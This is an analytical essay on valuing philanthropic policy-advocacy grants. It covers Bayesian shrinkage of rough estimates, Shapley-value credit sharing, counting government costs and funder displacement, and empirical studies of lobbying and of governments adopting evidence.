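The weight w is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very rough one. Because returns vary by large multiples, it makes sense to apply the formula to their base-10 logarithms. On this scale, 0 means as good as a typical grant, 1 means ten times as good and 2 means a hundred times as good. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of grants are between a third and three times as good as the typical one.

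One hypothetical grant, to a speculative policy campaign, is estimated at 100 times the typical grant, with an error standard deviation of 1. Another, to a well-studied programme, is estimated at 10 times the typical grant, with an error standard deviation of 0.2.

For the campaign, w = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. The adjusted estimate is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which corresponds to 2.5 times the typical grant.

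For the programme, w = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The adjusted estimate is 0.86 × 1 = 0.86, which corresponds to 7.3 times.

The adjustment takes the campaign from looking ten times better than the programme to looking about three times worse. Four independent estimates of 100 times could reverse the ranking again, because together they would halve the error and raise the campaign's adjusted figure to 10 times. The estimates would have to use different methods and data, because analysts who copy the same assumption share the same error. Karnofsky therefore gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

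He also criticises the common shortcut of cutting a speculative estimate by 90% or 99% and calling the result conservative. The right discount depends on how rough the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. In one of his examples, the value of a typical action is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that a new action is worth X, with a standard error also equal to X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). An estimate of 1 is then adjusted to 0.5, an estimate of 10 to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. The adjusted value falls as the estimate grows from 1 to 100, whereas with a fixed percentage discount it would rise.

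### How much depends on the prior?

The adjustment depends on how much grants really differ in value, which nobody can observe directly. The table shows the effect of raising the prior's standard deviation from 0.5 to 1 with both estimates unchanged. All values are multiples of the typical grant's value.

| | Prior standard deviation 0.5 | Prior standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative campaign, median | 2.5 | 10 |
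| Speculative campaign, mean | 4.3 | 38 |
| Well-studied programme, median | 7.3 | 9.2 |
| Well-studied programme, mean | 8.0 | 10 |

With the wider prior, the campaign is slightly ahead on the median and far ahead on the mean. A funder who wants to maximise expected value should compare the means, and the campaign's mean overtakes the programme's once the prior's standard deviation passes about 0.66. The ranking therefore changes if grants typically differ by a factor of 4.6 instead of 3.2, and few funders could say with confidence which factor is closer to the truth.

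David Barry, another commenter on the 2011 post, found a similar problem with the centre of the prior. He started from a published estimate of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and assumed that it was among the best 5% of results. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of ten, or $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. Karnofsky acknowledged the difficulty. He asked whether a deworming charity should be compared with other deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and noted that nobody had the average for any of these groups.

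Meta can estimate a prior from its own past experiments, but Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in an earlier version of their paper that such corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior. A funder of policy campaigns has fewer past cases from which to estimate a prior, and seldom learns their true value.

The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, objects that his examples use a normal distribution, whose thin tails make extreme values almost impossible. Under that distribution, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less likely than an average one. The reply quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's point that vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich countries. A prior that treats such differences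 as practically impossible conflicts with this evidence.

Using logarithms reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example above, a grant 100 times as good as the typical one lies four standard deviations out, so its prior probability is about 1 in 32,000. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that a study contains a serious mistake that would make an ordinary grant look this good. The mistake is then about 300 times as likely as a grant that really is this good, so a funder would dismiss even a strong study of a true outlier. Extreme values are more common under a power law, which has thicker tails. With the exponent the reply uses in one of its examples, the chance of such a grant is about 1 in 2,000.

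The right prior probably depends on what the funder is comparing. Shulman's example covers life-saving work in both rich and poor countries, where costs differ enormously. A global health funder choosing between proposals that have already passed its first checks has reason to expect a narrower spread, and so to discount an exceptional estimate more heavily.

Shrinking an estimate towards a prior can also count the same scepticism twice. As *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* points out, the formula assumes that the estimate contains no prior. If staff have already lowered a campaign's estimated chance of success because the result seemed too good to be true, shrinking the estimate again will make it too low. An outsider who sees only the final figure can't tell how much staff have already adjusted it.

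Karnofsky did not expect funders to use the formula to produce final figures. He thought a reasonable calculation was usually impossible, and that an openly stated intuition could be more accurate than a formula that left out most of what the funder knew. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, agreed in the comments. He saw the adjustment mainly as a way to show that a rough estimate is misleading, and doubted that anyone could usefully calculate the expected value of something like promoting the rule of law.

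## Who gets the credit when several actors were needed?

A funder who knew exactly how much good a new law had done would still have to decide how much of it to credit to one grant. Suppose two charities campaigned for a law that produced 100 units of benefit. If the law needed both campaigns, each charity has a counterfactual impact of 100, because the law would have failed without its campaign. The two impacts add up to 200, twice the law's benefit. If either campaign would have been enough on its own, each charity has a counterfactual impact of 0, because the law would have passed anyway.

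Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that neither had any counterfactual impact on its invention, since the other would have invented it anyway.

### Dividing a joint result

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a rule for sharing out a joint result. Imagine that the actors join a project one at a time, and note how much the total rises when each one joins. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

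Shapley value of an actor = average over all orders of (value once the actor has joined − value just before)

If both campaigns are needed to pass the law, the first charity to join adds 0 and the second adds 100. Each charity comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each averages 50. If either campaign alone is enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds 0, so each again averages 50.

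Shapley values add up to the total benefit. Actors who contribute equally get equal credit, and an actor who never adds anything gets none. If the actors work on two separate projects, each actor's credit for the two combined is the sum of its credit for each. The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that has all four properties.

Sempere argues that funders should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact, because double counting can lead to bad choices. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If both give to the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15. That looks better than 10, but the joint project produces only 15 units in total, while the separate projects would produce 20. The Shapley value of the joint project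 is 7.5 for each of them, so if they both maximised Shapley value, they would choose the separate projects.

However, a donor deciding where to send the next dollar needs to know what that dollar will change. Suppose Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and can't get the money back. Alice's $1,000 would now add 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere, so she should complete the joint project. If she compared Shapley values, she would choose wrongly, because her share of the joint project would be 7.5 units and the alternative would be worth 10. Counterfactual reasoning goes wrong in Sempere's version only because Alice and Bob each treat the other's decision as settled when it is still open. If they compared plans first, they would see that their separate projects would produce 20 units in total and the joint project only 15.

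The Shapley value can also lead funders to duplicate one another's work. Suppose a foundation can fund either a vaccination drive worth 100 units, which another funder will pay for anyway, or an equally expensive project worth 40 units, which nobody else will fund. The foundation's Shapley value is 50 for the drive and 40 for the other project, while its counterfactual impact is 0 and 40 respectively. A foundation that followed the Shapley value would fund the drive, and the world would get 100 units instead of 140.

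Sempere argues, with an informal proof, that actors who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. This example is a counterexample, because both funders can end up paying for the drive when neither would give up 50 units of credit for 40. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. That claim is too strong for choosing grants, although using the Shapley value does stop several charities from each claiming full credit for the same success.

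Sempere also describes an awkward result of his own approach. Suppose saving a life takes four organisations, each of which spends $5,000. Each saves a life for $5,000 if we measure counterfactual impact, but for $20,000, the total the four spent, if we use Shapley values. A charity that switched to Shapley values would therefore report four times the cost per life saved of one that didn't, even if their work were equally good.

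The other problem is that the answer depends on how one groups the actors. In a hypothetical example, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity raises this to 35% by spending $100,000 on reminders. If the government is counted as one actor, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government is counted as ten agencies, and vaccination needs all of them, the charity's Shapley value falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each. The charity's counterfactual impact is 500,000 vaccinations, at $0.20 each, either way.

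### The rules funders use

Hickman describes two simpler rules that Coefficient Giving uses when it is one of several funders. If staff know what everyone spent, they take credit in proportion to cost. A funder that paid half the cost of a project worth 10 million Coefficient Giving dollars would claim 5 million. If staff don't know, as often happens when several charities advocate for the same policy, they choose a share by judgment.

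The table compares credit by cost with the other two rules. It assumes that a law worth 100 units needed two campaigns, one costing $9 million and the other $1 million.

| Rule | Credit, larger campaign | Credit, smaller campaign | Units per $1 million, larger | Units per $1 million, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | 100 | 100 | 11 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 50 | 50 | 5.6 | 50 |
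| Share of cost | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under the cost rule, both campaigns have the same return because a funder's credit is the total benefit multiplied by its share of the spending. Dividing that credit by the funder's own spending gives the total benefit divided by the total spending, which is the same for every funder. The rule avoids double counting, but it can't show whether one funder's money mattered more than another's. If the larger campaign could have won with $5 million, it would still get full credit for the $4 million it wasted. The funder also has to decide whose spending to include in the total, and may not know what volunteers, ministries or rival campaigns contributed.

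A share chosen by judgment can take such details into account, as with the 10% credit for developing the lead-paint scanner. But nothing ensures that different funders' shares add up to 100%. If three funders each claim half the credit for a company's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, they claim 150% in total. A share can also overlap with the speed-up. If staff count only five years of benefit because others would have won the law later, also lowering the credit share for that reason would adjust for those others twice.

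### Whose costs count?

A campaign for a new law can look very cheap if the estimate counts only the campaign's own budget. Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that researches ideas for new charities and helps people start them, published estimates for road-safety campaigns with and without the government's costs. Cox (2022), in *Health and Development Policy*, gives the cost per "DALY equivalent", which is a DALY averted or an economic gain of the same value:

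| Campaign | Charity's cost only | Charity's and government's cost | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear seat belts, Egypt | $17 | $90 | 81% |
| Seat belts for everyone, Mexico | $19 | $48 | 60% |
| Urban speed limit of 50 km/h, Brazil | $3 | $42 | 93% |
| Package of road-safety laws, Egypt | $6 | $59 | 90% |
| Package of road-safety laws, Brazil | $5 | $79 | 94% |

The ranking depends on whose spending is counted. If only the charity's spending counts, the Egyptian seat-belt campaign is slightly cheaper than the Mexican one, and the Brazilian speed limit costs about a sixth as much as either. If the government's spending counts too, the Mexican campaign costs about half as much as the Egyptian one and only slightly more than the Brazilian speed limit.

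The estimates of the government's costs are rough. For Egypt, Cox averaged three figures. The first was the $300,000 cost of a year-long seat-belt campaign in a South African city, scaled up by the number of registered cars. The second was the cost of hiring extra traffic sergeants, scaled up from the same campaign. The third came from a campaign in Guangzhou, China.

The case for counting everyone's money is that public money has other uses. If only the campaign's own spending counted, a $100,000 campaign that persuaded a government to spend $100 million on a programme costing $10,000 per healthy year would appear to buy healthy years for $10 each. Almost any campaign with a small chance of redirecting a large enough budget would look good on this basis. David Manheim, in a 2023 comment on *How to think about cost-effectiveness when the US government is paying?*, notes that policy analysts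 usually compare the total benefit to society with the total spent. Donors in the effective-altruism movement, who try to do as much good as possible with their money, usually count the benefit per dollar of their own. Manheim adds that money a government forces businesses to spend is also a cost to society. By the same reasoning, a full account of a lower speed limit would include drivers' lost time, which neither of Cox's cost columns covers.

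The case for counting only the charity's money is that donors control only their own budgets. But they then have to subtract from the benefits whatever the government's money would otherwise have achieved. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) illustrates this with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on "magic pills", which causes the government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have used its $5,000 to save 250.

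Counting all the money gives $10,000 ÷ 1,000, or $10 per life. GiveWell used this method in 2011.

From 2014 to 2016, GiveWell would have halved the government's costs in a case like this one, because the government's $5,000 would have saved 250 lives elsewhere, half as many as the 500 saved by each $5,000 spent on the pills. The total cost would then have been $7,500 for 1,000 lives, or $7.50 per life. Since 2017, GiveWell has counted only the charity's $5,000 and subtracted the 250 lives from the 1,000, which gives $5,000 ÷ 750, or about $6.67 per life.

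The same subtraction works for the Egyptian seat-belt law, where the government spends $73 for every $17 the charity spends. If the government would otherwise have bought healthy years at $730 each, its $73 would have bought a tenth of one, so each healthy year the campaign gains is a net gain of 0.9. The charity's cost per net healthy year is then $17 ÷ 0.9, or about $19. If the government could have bought a healthy year for $146, the charity's cost rises to $34. At $73, the campaign produces no net health gain, although its cost per healthy year is still $17 counting only the charity's spending, or $90 counting the government's as well.

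Subtracting the good that government money would otherwise have done is the right method for a donor, but few donors know how much good that is. In 2018 GiveWell assumed it was about 75% as much as cash transfers would do, and called this a very rough guess. The total cost is therefore a useful check. A law that costs $48 per healthy year in total is probably a good use of public money even if the alternative was fairly good, but a law that looks cheap only when the charity's spending is counted by itself may not be.

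### When one funder's money moves another's

Funders also displace one another. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) gives figures for seasonal malaria chemoprevention, a programme that gives young children preventive medicine during the malaria season. In Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, GiveWell saw a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay if it didn't. In Togo, it put the chance at 65%. It estimated that the Global Fund's money would otherwise do about 14% as much good as the programme. Applying that figure to both funders gives the share of the programme's value that remains after displacement:

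Sokoto: 1 − 20% × (1 − 14%) = 83%

Togo: 1 − 65% × (1 − 14%) = 44%

Displacement alone would make a grant in Togo about half as valuable as one in Sokoto. It accounts for much of the gap between GiveWell's full estimates, which were about 11 times the value of cash in Togo and 30 times in Sokoto. When a reader asked where the percentages came from, a GiveWell employee called them "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has occasionally checked such guesses by looking at whether programmes it turned down found money elsewhere.

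Founders Pledge uses a simpler model for organisations that raise money for other charities. Flynn-Do (2022), in *Giving Multipliers*, imagines a charity that can use $100, which a large benefactor will provide in full if nobody else does. A donor who gives the charity $50 leaves its budget unchanged and frees $50 of the benefactor's money, so the effect of the gift is whatever the benefactor does with that $50.

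The model extends this to a group of funders who agree about every opportunity and share one budget. They fund the best opportunities first, and the bar is the value of the best one they can't yet afford. If an outsider gives $1 million to a project worth three times the bar, the group moves $1 million of its own money from that project to one at the bar. The outsider's gift is therefore worth only as much as a gift at the bar, however good the project is. A gift to a project below the bar displaces nothing, so it is worth what that project achieves.

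For a fundraising organisation, Founders Pledge can count the dollars raised and reduce the total to account for money that goes to weaker charities. Flynn-Do also adjusts for other work the staff could have done. In an invented example, an organisation raises $10 for every dollar it spends. Multiplying by 0.42 for the staff's time and 0.57 for the quality of the charities leaves about $2.40 per dollar spent.

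Flynn-Do lists several ways real funders differ from the model. They disagree about which projects are best, and some know of opportunities that others don't. One grant can also attract other money instead of displacing it, for example when a funder is reluctant to pay a charity's whole budget. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell are close to the model in some respects, since Coefficient Giving pays for many of GiveWell's recommendations. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to those recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expected other funders to give more in future.

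Abraham Rowe (2025) applies similar reasoning to donor advisers in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*. Suppose an adviser persuades a careful donor to move $1 million from a charity that produces 95 units of value per dollar to one that produces 105, a gain of 10 million units. Persuading a less careful foundation to move $1 million from a useless project to one that produces 10 units per dollar also gains 10 million units, even though that project is only about a tenth as cost-effective as either of the careful donor's charities.

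The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show which donor an adviser should approach. Rowe acknowledges that the best charities may differ enormously from one another. If the careful donor could move from 100 units per dollar to 1,000, the gain would be 90 times as large as the less careful foundation's. Caroline Mills, who has worked in fundraising for a decade, replied that changing the minds of donors who don't already care about cost-effectiveness is painstaking and usually fails. If the gains are equal, an adviser who succeeds with one in five careful donors and one in fifty others should choose the careful donors.

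Advocacy aimed at governments raises the same issue. Giving What We Can's *Is it good to campaign for increased government aid to cost effective interventions* considers a charity that campaigns for more aid spending on mosquito nets. If the money comes from other health aid, the campaign may achieve little, because initial research suggested that health aid programmes are on average about as cost-effective as nets. A successful campaign might also increase the whole aid budget in the longer run, but Giving What We Can did not include this in its analysis.

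The value of the $1 million campaign described earlier, which redirects an expected $10 million of a health budget, depends on the same question. If the new programme does twice as much good per dollar as the old one, the expected gain equals the good done by spending $10 million on the old programme. If the new programme is only 5% better, the expected gain equals the good done by spending $500,000 on the old one, which is half of what the campaign cost.

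## What have studies measured about attempts to change policy?

The health-budget campaign's one-in-ten chance of success is invented. A funder assessing a real campaign needs to estimate its chance of success, and several studies can help. In some, researchers informed or lobbied a randomly chosen group of politicians and compared them with the rest. In others, researchers tracked proposals through the United States Congress to see which became law.

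### Telling mayors about research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a 45-minute talk could change what Brazilian municipalities do. The talk was about tax reminder letters, which are cheap and have worked in several randomised trials. In Peru, for example, a simple letter raised compliance by 10%. The study covered 1,818 mayors attending a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to the talk, where a local instructor presented the results of the trials. Fifteen to 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders.

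About 32% of the municipalities in the control group adopted the letters. Attending the session raised this by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Because only 38% of the invited mayors attended, an invitation raised adoption by about 4 points on average. A charity planning a similar session could expect roughly one extra municipality to adopt the letters for every 25 mayors it invited.

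The conditions favoured adoption. Brazilian mayors have considerable power to adopt policies on their own, few people object to tax reminder letters, and the invitation came from a national association of municipalities that the mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the mayors may have responded more to the recommendation than to the evidence behind it. The survey showed that more municipalities sent reminders, but the researchers had no data on whether people then paid more tax.

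A separate experiment with 764 municipal officials suggests that evidence has some influence. The officials guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, and then saw the result of a real study. On average they moved their guesses about a third of the way towards the result, although about a quarter did not change their guesses.

### How often do governments adopt what works?

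*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. The cities went on to use the tested message in only 27% of cases, even though the evidence came from their own trials and their staff had helped to design the messages and had dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. Researchers and other specialists had forecast 32%.

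The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had a positive and statistically significant effect, and 25% of those that seemed to make things worse. Whether the city already sent a similar letter or email mattered much more. Cities adopted the tested message in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when they already sent a similar one, and in 6 of 52 cases (12%) when they did not. The forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points between the two groups, but it was 55.

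Nobody assigned the trials to these two groups at random, so the gap could partly reflect other differences. But it was just as large when DellaVigna and colleagues compared trials within the same city. They attribute the gap mainly to inertia, since a city can easily edit a letter it already sends, but a new one needs staff and a place in somebody's routine. City employees told them that backing from senior decision-makers would help most, and ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. Overall, the cities gained about a third of the improvement they would have seen from adopting every message that worked.

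Adoption rates matter for grants that pay for research or technical tools, because the benefit depends on a government using the result. The lead-paint scanner estimate assumed that countries with 20% of the burden would adopt the new test. For most regulators the test would be a new procedure, so the closest comparison is the 12% adoption rate for new letters. Using 12% instead of 20% lowers the scanner's estimated return from about 6,700 to 4,000. The 12% rate was measured in city billing departments, not national paint regulators, so it is only a rough guide.

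### Lobbying legislators

Legislators are harder to study than mayors because no legislator can adopt a policy alone. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments conducted with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. In each experiment, a lobbyist gave information about pending bills to randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers counted how many publicly supported the bills by co-sponsoring them or posting on Twitter. In the first experiment, an employee of the legislature gave the same briefings to another random group.

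| Experiment | Who gave the information | Support in control group | Effect, in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Veterans' bills, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 16.3% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 1. Veterans' bills, 2016 | Legislative staffer, in person | 16.3% | +4.0 (3.1) |
| 2. College funding, 2016 | A college's lobbyist, by email | 2.9% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 3. College funding, 2017 | Same lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
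| 4. Student aid, 2018 | Head of a trade association, by email | 0% | 0.0 |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators listen to neutral staff but are wary of lobbyists. This trial provides only weak evidence that legislators listen to neutral staff. The staffer's raw advantage over the control group was about 10 points, but it fell to 4 once the researchers adjusted for the staffer having, by chance, more of the popular bills. With a standard error of 3.1 points, the true effect could easily be zero. A trial with the same staffer a year earlier does support the claim about neutral staff, because the briefings in that trial raised co-sponsorship by about 5 points.

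The results for lobbyists also don't rule out modest effects. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval extends to an increase of almost 3 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the control group's 16.3%. The second and third experiments tested only the effect of a one-page research report, not lobbying as a whole, because the lobbyist asked every legislator to post in support and sent the report only to the treatment group. All four experiments took place after the bills had been drafted, when a lobbyist has fewer chances to shape them.

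Other experiments give mixed results. Camp and colleagues cite one in which a phone call from an interest group made legislators no more likely to support its bill, although calls from constituents may have helped. In another, lobbying legislators' staff raised the legislators' public support for a budget item by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner instead of meeting in the capitol building. These experiments measured individual legislators' positions, so the 12-point increase is not a direct estimate of how much lobbying raises the chance of passing a law.

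### Small changes in probability that still pay

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, traced 538 energy policies through the Congress of 2007–2008 to estimate the effect of lobbying on laws themselves. A policy here is one proposal on one issue. Counting policies instead of bills matters because Congress often moves a proposal from a failed bill into a successful one. For example, it rejected one energy bill but later put that bill's solar tax credit into the law that rescued the banks.

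Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies, or 8.4%, and more than 70% never got out of committee. Energy companies and their associations spent about $608 million on lobbying over the two years. Kang estimates that this spending changed the average policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. A group lobbying alone would have to spend $3 million or more to change a policy's chance by 1.2 percentage points. When groups lobby on opposite sides, their efforts partly cancel, which removes about 20% of the direct effect.

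The spending still paid off. A policy was worth more than $500 million to the average group, and 1.2% of $500 million is $6 million, twice the cost of the lobbying. Kang estimates an average return of between 137% and 152%. Unlike the results of an experiment, these figures depend on a model's assumption that companies choose how much to spend by weighing the likely gain against the cost.

At Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 per healthy year, a charity's $3 million campaign has to gain an expected 30,000 healthy years. If the campaign raises a law's chance of passing by 1.2 percentage points, the law must be worth 2.5 million healthy years. A national tobacco tax in a large country might be worth that much, but a minor labelling rule would not. A charity may get more for its money than an energy company in Washington, particularly where few others are lobbying. Kang's figures still show that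 a funder can reasonably pay for a very small change in probability if the law matters enough.

Kang's estimate covers only whether Congress enacted proposals that had been introduced. *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* leaves the effect of lobbying on the content of legislation to future research. This kind of data would not capture a charity's success in persuading officials to write a stricter limit into a draft rule.

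### Does the side with more money win?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008), the broadest study of American lobbying, found that money is a poor predictor of who wins. To include little-known issues as well as famous ones, the team picked organisations at random from official lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees social workers receive in nursing homes, and the team followed each for about four years.

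*Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner, 2008) reports that policy stayed the same on most of the 98 issues studied. It was unchanged on 68 of them after two years and on 58 after four. When policy did change, the change was usually large. Of the 40 changes after four years, 27 were significant.

The team grouped the participants on each issue into sides that wanted the same outcome. Across the 214 sides, the correlation between a side's resources and its success was 0.08, which is not statistically significant. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 50% of the time, but the side with more high-level allies in government won 78% of the time.

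One reason is that rich and poor groups often fight on the same side, so a single outcome counts as a win for both. Baumgartner also argues that existing policy already reflects the power of wealthy groups. They would probably have already changed the laws they could, and the remaining disputes are those where their money was not enough. Money may therefore have a large influence on current law even if the correlation is weak.

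The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts this with a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that across more than 2,000 policy questions, the positions of the leading interest groups and industries predicted what government did much better than public opinion did. Both findings can be true, because if powerful groups mostly oppose change and most proposals fail anyway, the groups' positions will match the outcomes even when an extra dollar of lobbying achieves nothing.

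Baumgartner's statistical model estimates the chance of success, which is closer to what a funder needs. For a side trying to change policy, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources raised the modelled chance of success from 17% to 32%. If the president's administration actively opposed the change, the chance was 6%, compared with 24% if it did not. The link with resources had disappeared after four years, and well-funded groups may choose easier fights. A charity therefore should not assume that a bigger budget will double its chances, but it has good reason to lower its estimate sharply if the administration opposes the change.

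A campaign with strong support can still fail. *Does Money Buy Power* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes an attempt to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills, which Congress had introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Nearly 100 groups supported abolition and nobody organised against it. In May 2000 the House of Representatives passed the bill with only two votes against, but the Senate put it off because it had other priorities. Supporters then attached it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next session, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone. Six years after the House vote, the tax authority stopped collecting the tax on long-distance calls once several courts had ruled against it.

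### A pesticide ban in Nepal

GiveWell's grant to the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention is an example of what an estimate looks like when a campaign succeeds. In August 2017 GiveWell recommended $1.3 million over two years for the centre to identify the pesticides most often used in suicides in India and Nepal, and to press both governments to ban them. The main evidence that bans save lives came from Sri Lanka, where the overall suicide rate fell substantially after a series of bans. Medical records there suggested that part of the fall came from people taking less lethal pesticides. Michael Eddleston, one of the centre's founders, had helped argue for some of those bans.

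Two GiveWell staff members recorded forecasts when they made the grant. GiveWell reported that Elie Hassenfeld put the chance that Nepal would ban at least one of the three pesticides most often used in suicides by July 2020 at 33%, while James Snowden put it at 55%. For a ban in at least one Indian state, they gave 15% and 35% respectively. Although they had read the same evidence, an estimate based on Snowden's figure for Nepal would have been two-thirds higher than one based on Hassenfeld's.

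In 2019 Nepal deregistered two pesticides that accounted for about 55% of the country's pesticide suicides. GiveWell wrote in August 2021 that the centre's work had led to this decision. Its best guess was that the ban would prevent hundreds of deaths a year, making the grant substantially more cost-effective than further donations to its top charities, but it said several particularly uncertain assumptions made the comparison difficult.

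The centre's role is uncertain, because Nepal might have banned the pesticides a few years later without it. In an invented example, the ban prevents 200 deaths a year. If the centre deserves full credit for bringing the ban forward by five years, the grant prevented 1,000 deaths at $1,300 each. If it deserves half the credit for a speed-up of two years, the grant prevented 200 deaths at $6,500 each. The first figure is about a third of the $3,700 per life saved that GiveWell estimates for mosquito nets in Ituri, and the second is well above it. To narrow the range, someone would have to trace the decision through documents and interviews with the officials who made it.

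GiveWell also had to assume that the ban would work, though people might switch to another lethal pesticide or buy the banned ones across the open border with India. One doctoral thesis found that 6.5% of the pesticides used in Nepal were illegal purchases. GiveWell's staff also disagreed about the moral value of preventing a suicide, although their best guess was that the centre mostly prevents impulsive ones.

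The estimate of hundreds of deaths was a prediction. In August 2021 GiveWell did not yet know whether suicides had fallen, and it expected to find out within two to three years. A simple comparison of the years before and after the ban would be hard to interpret, because the COVID-19 pandemic began soon after the ban and could have changed the suicide rate in either direction. By August 2021 GiveWell had recommended another $7.2 million for the centre to continue in India and Nepal and expand to China. It considered pesticides a promising area partly because donors spent little on the problem relative to the harm.

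### Which past cases count as similar?

A funder who wants a base rate has to decide which past cases resemble the new one. In an online discussion, a reader called implausible an estimate that a one-year, $208,000 campaign for a tax on sugary drinks had a 55% chance of success. The reader suggested looking at what lobbying costs in the United States and how often new regulations pass. The estimate's author accepted that 55% might be too optimistic, but replied that where campaigners had sought such taxes, they had succeeded about 90% of the time. The author also thought American lobbying was a poor guide because governments in poorer countries are more willing to listen to charities.

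Each of the following rates could serve as a starting point:

| Cases counted | Number | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Energy policies introduced in Congress that became law within two years | 538 | 8% |
| Lobbied federal issues on which policy changed at all within two years | 98 | 31% |
| The same issues, within four years | 98 | 41% |
| City trials of a new message that the city kept using | 52 | 12% |
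| City trials of a change to an existing message that the city kept using | 21 | 67% |
| Known campaigns for taxes on sugary drinks | | About 90% |

Starting from 8% instead of 55% would cut the campaign's estimated return by about 85%, and starting from 31% would cut it by almost half. The highest rate comes from the most similar cases but is also the most likely to be wrong. As the author pointed out, campaigners tend to try where conditions are good, and newspapers report the taxes that pass, while ministries often drop failed proposals without the public noticing. If 30 of 100 campaigns succeed, and the public hears about every success but only one failure in 20, about 90% of the known campaigns will be successes. A true rate of 30% could therefore produce the author's figure.

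Charities' records have the same weakness. Vital Strategies, a public health organisation, told GiveWell that it had contributed to 43 policy changes in 12 countries between 2018 and 2020, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. Funders are better placed to calculate one because they know about the grants that failed. In January 2020, for example, GiveWell recommended $250,000 for a network of charities to seek lead-paint rules in several Southeast Asian countries. By August 2021, Vietnam had passed a ban and GiveWell reported limited progress elsewhere. A few dozen such grants, recorded before anyone knew the outcome, would make a better reference class for the sugary-drinks campaign than the cases drawn from Congress or newspapers.

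A success rate also differs from a campaign's effect, because some of the countries that taxed sugary drinks would have done so without a campaign, just as Congress would have enacted nearly all of Kang's 45 energy policies without lobbying. If a country has a 40% chance of adopting a tax anyway, a campaign that raises the chance to 55% adds only 15 percentage points.

Most measured effects are well below what funders assume. When GiveWell recommended $15 million for alcohol policy in 2021, it guessed that the work would raise the chance of a 10% price increase through taxes by 35 percentage points within five years, and the chance of other alcohol policies by 45 points. It called these guesses "necessarily subjective" and was not confident that they were well calibrated. The Brazilian session added 10 points among the mayors who attended, and $3 million of energy lobbying added about one.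 The alcohol programme is much more intensive, with staff working inside government agencies for years. None of the experiments tested anything like it, so they don't refute GiveWell's figures. But anyone who assumes an effect of 35 points needs a reason to expect this work to do so much better than the attempts researchers have measured.

### Large reforms and slow effects

These studies measure ordinary attempts better than the rare successes that may matter most. If one campaign in 100 wins a reform worth 1,000 ordinary victories, that reform accounts for more than 90% of the value of all 100 campaigns. A random sample of 98 campaigns would have a 37% chance of including no such reform, and would then make advocacy look at most a tenth as valuable as it is. Experiments, such as those that randomly assign mayors to a talk, are even less likely to capture a major reform, because researchers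 cannot randomly assign countries to a new health system.

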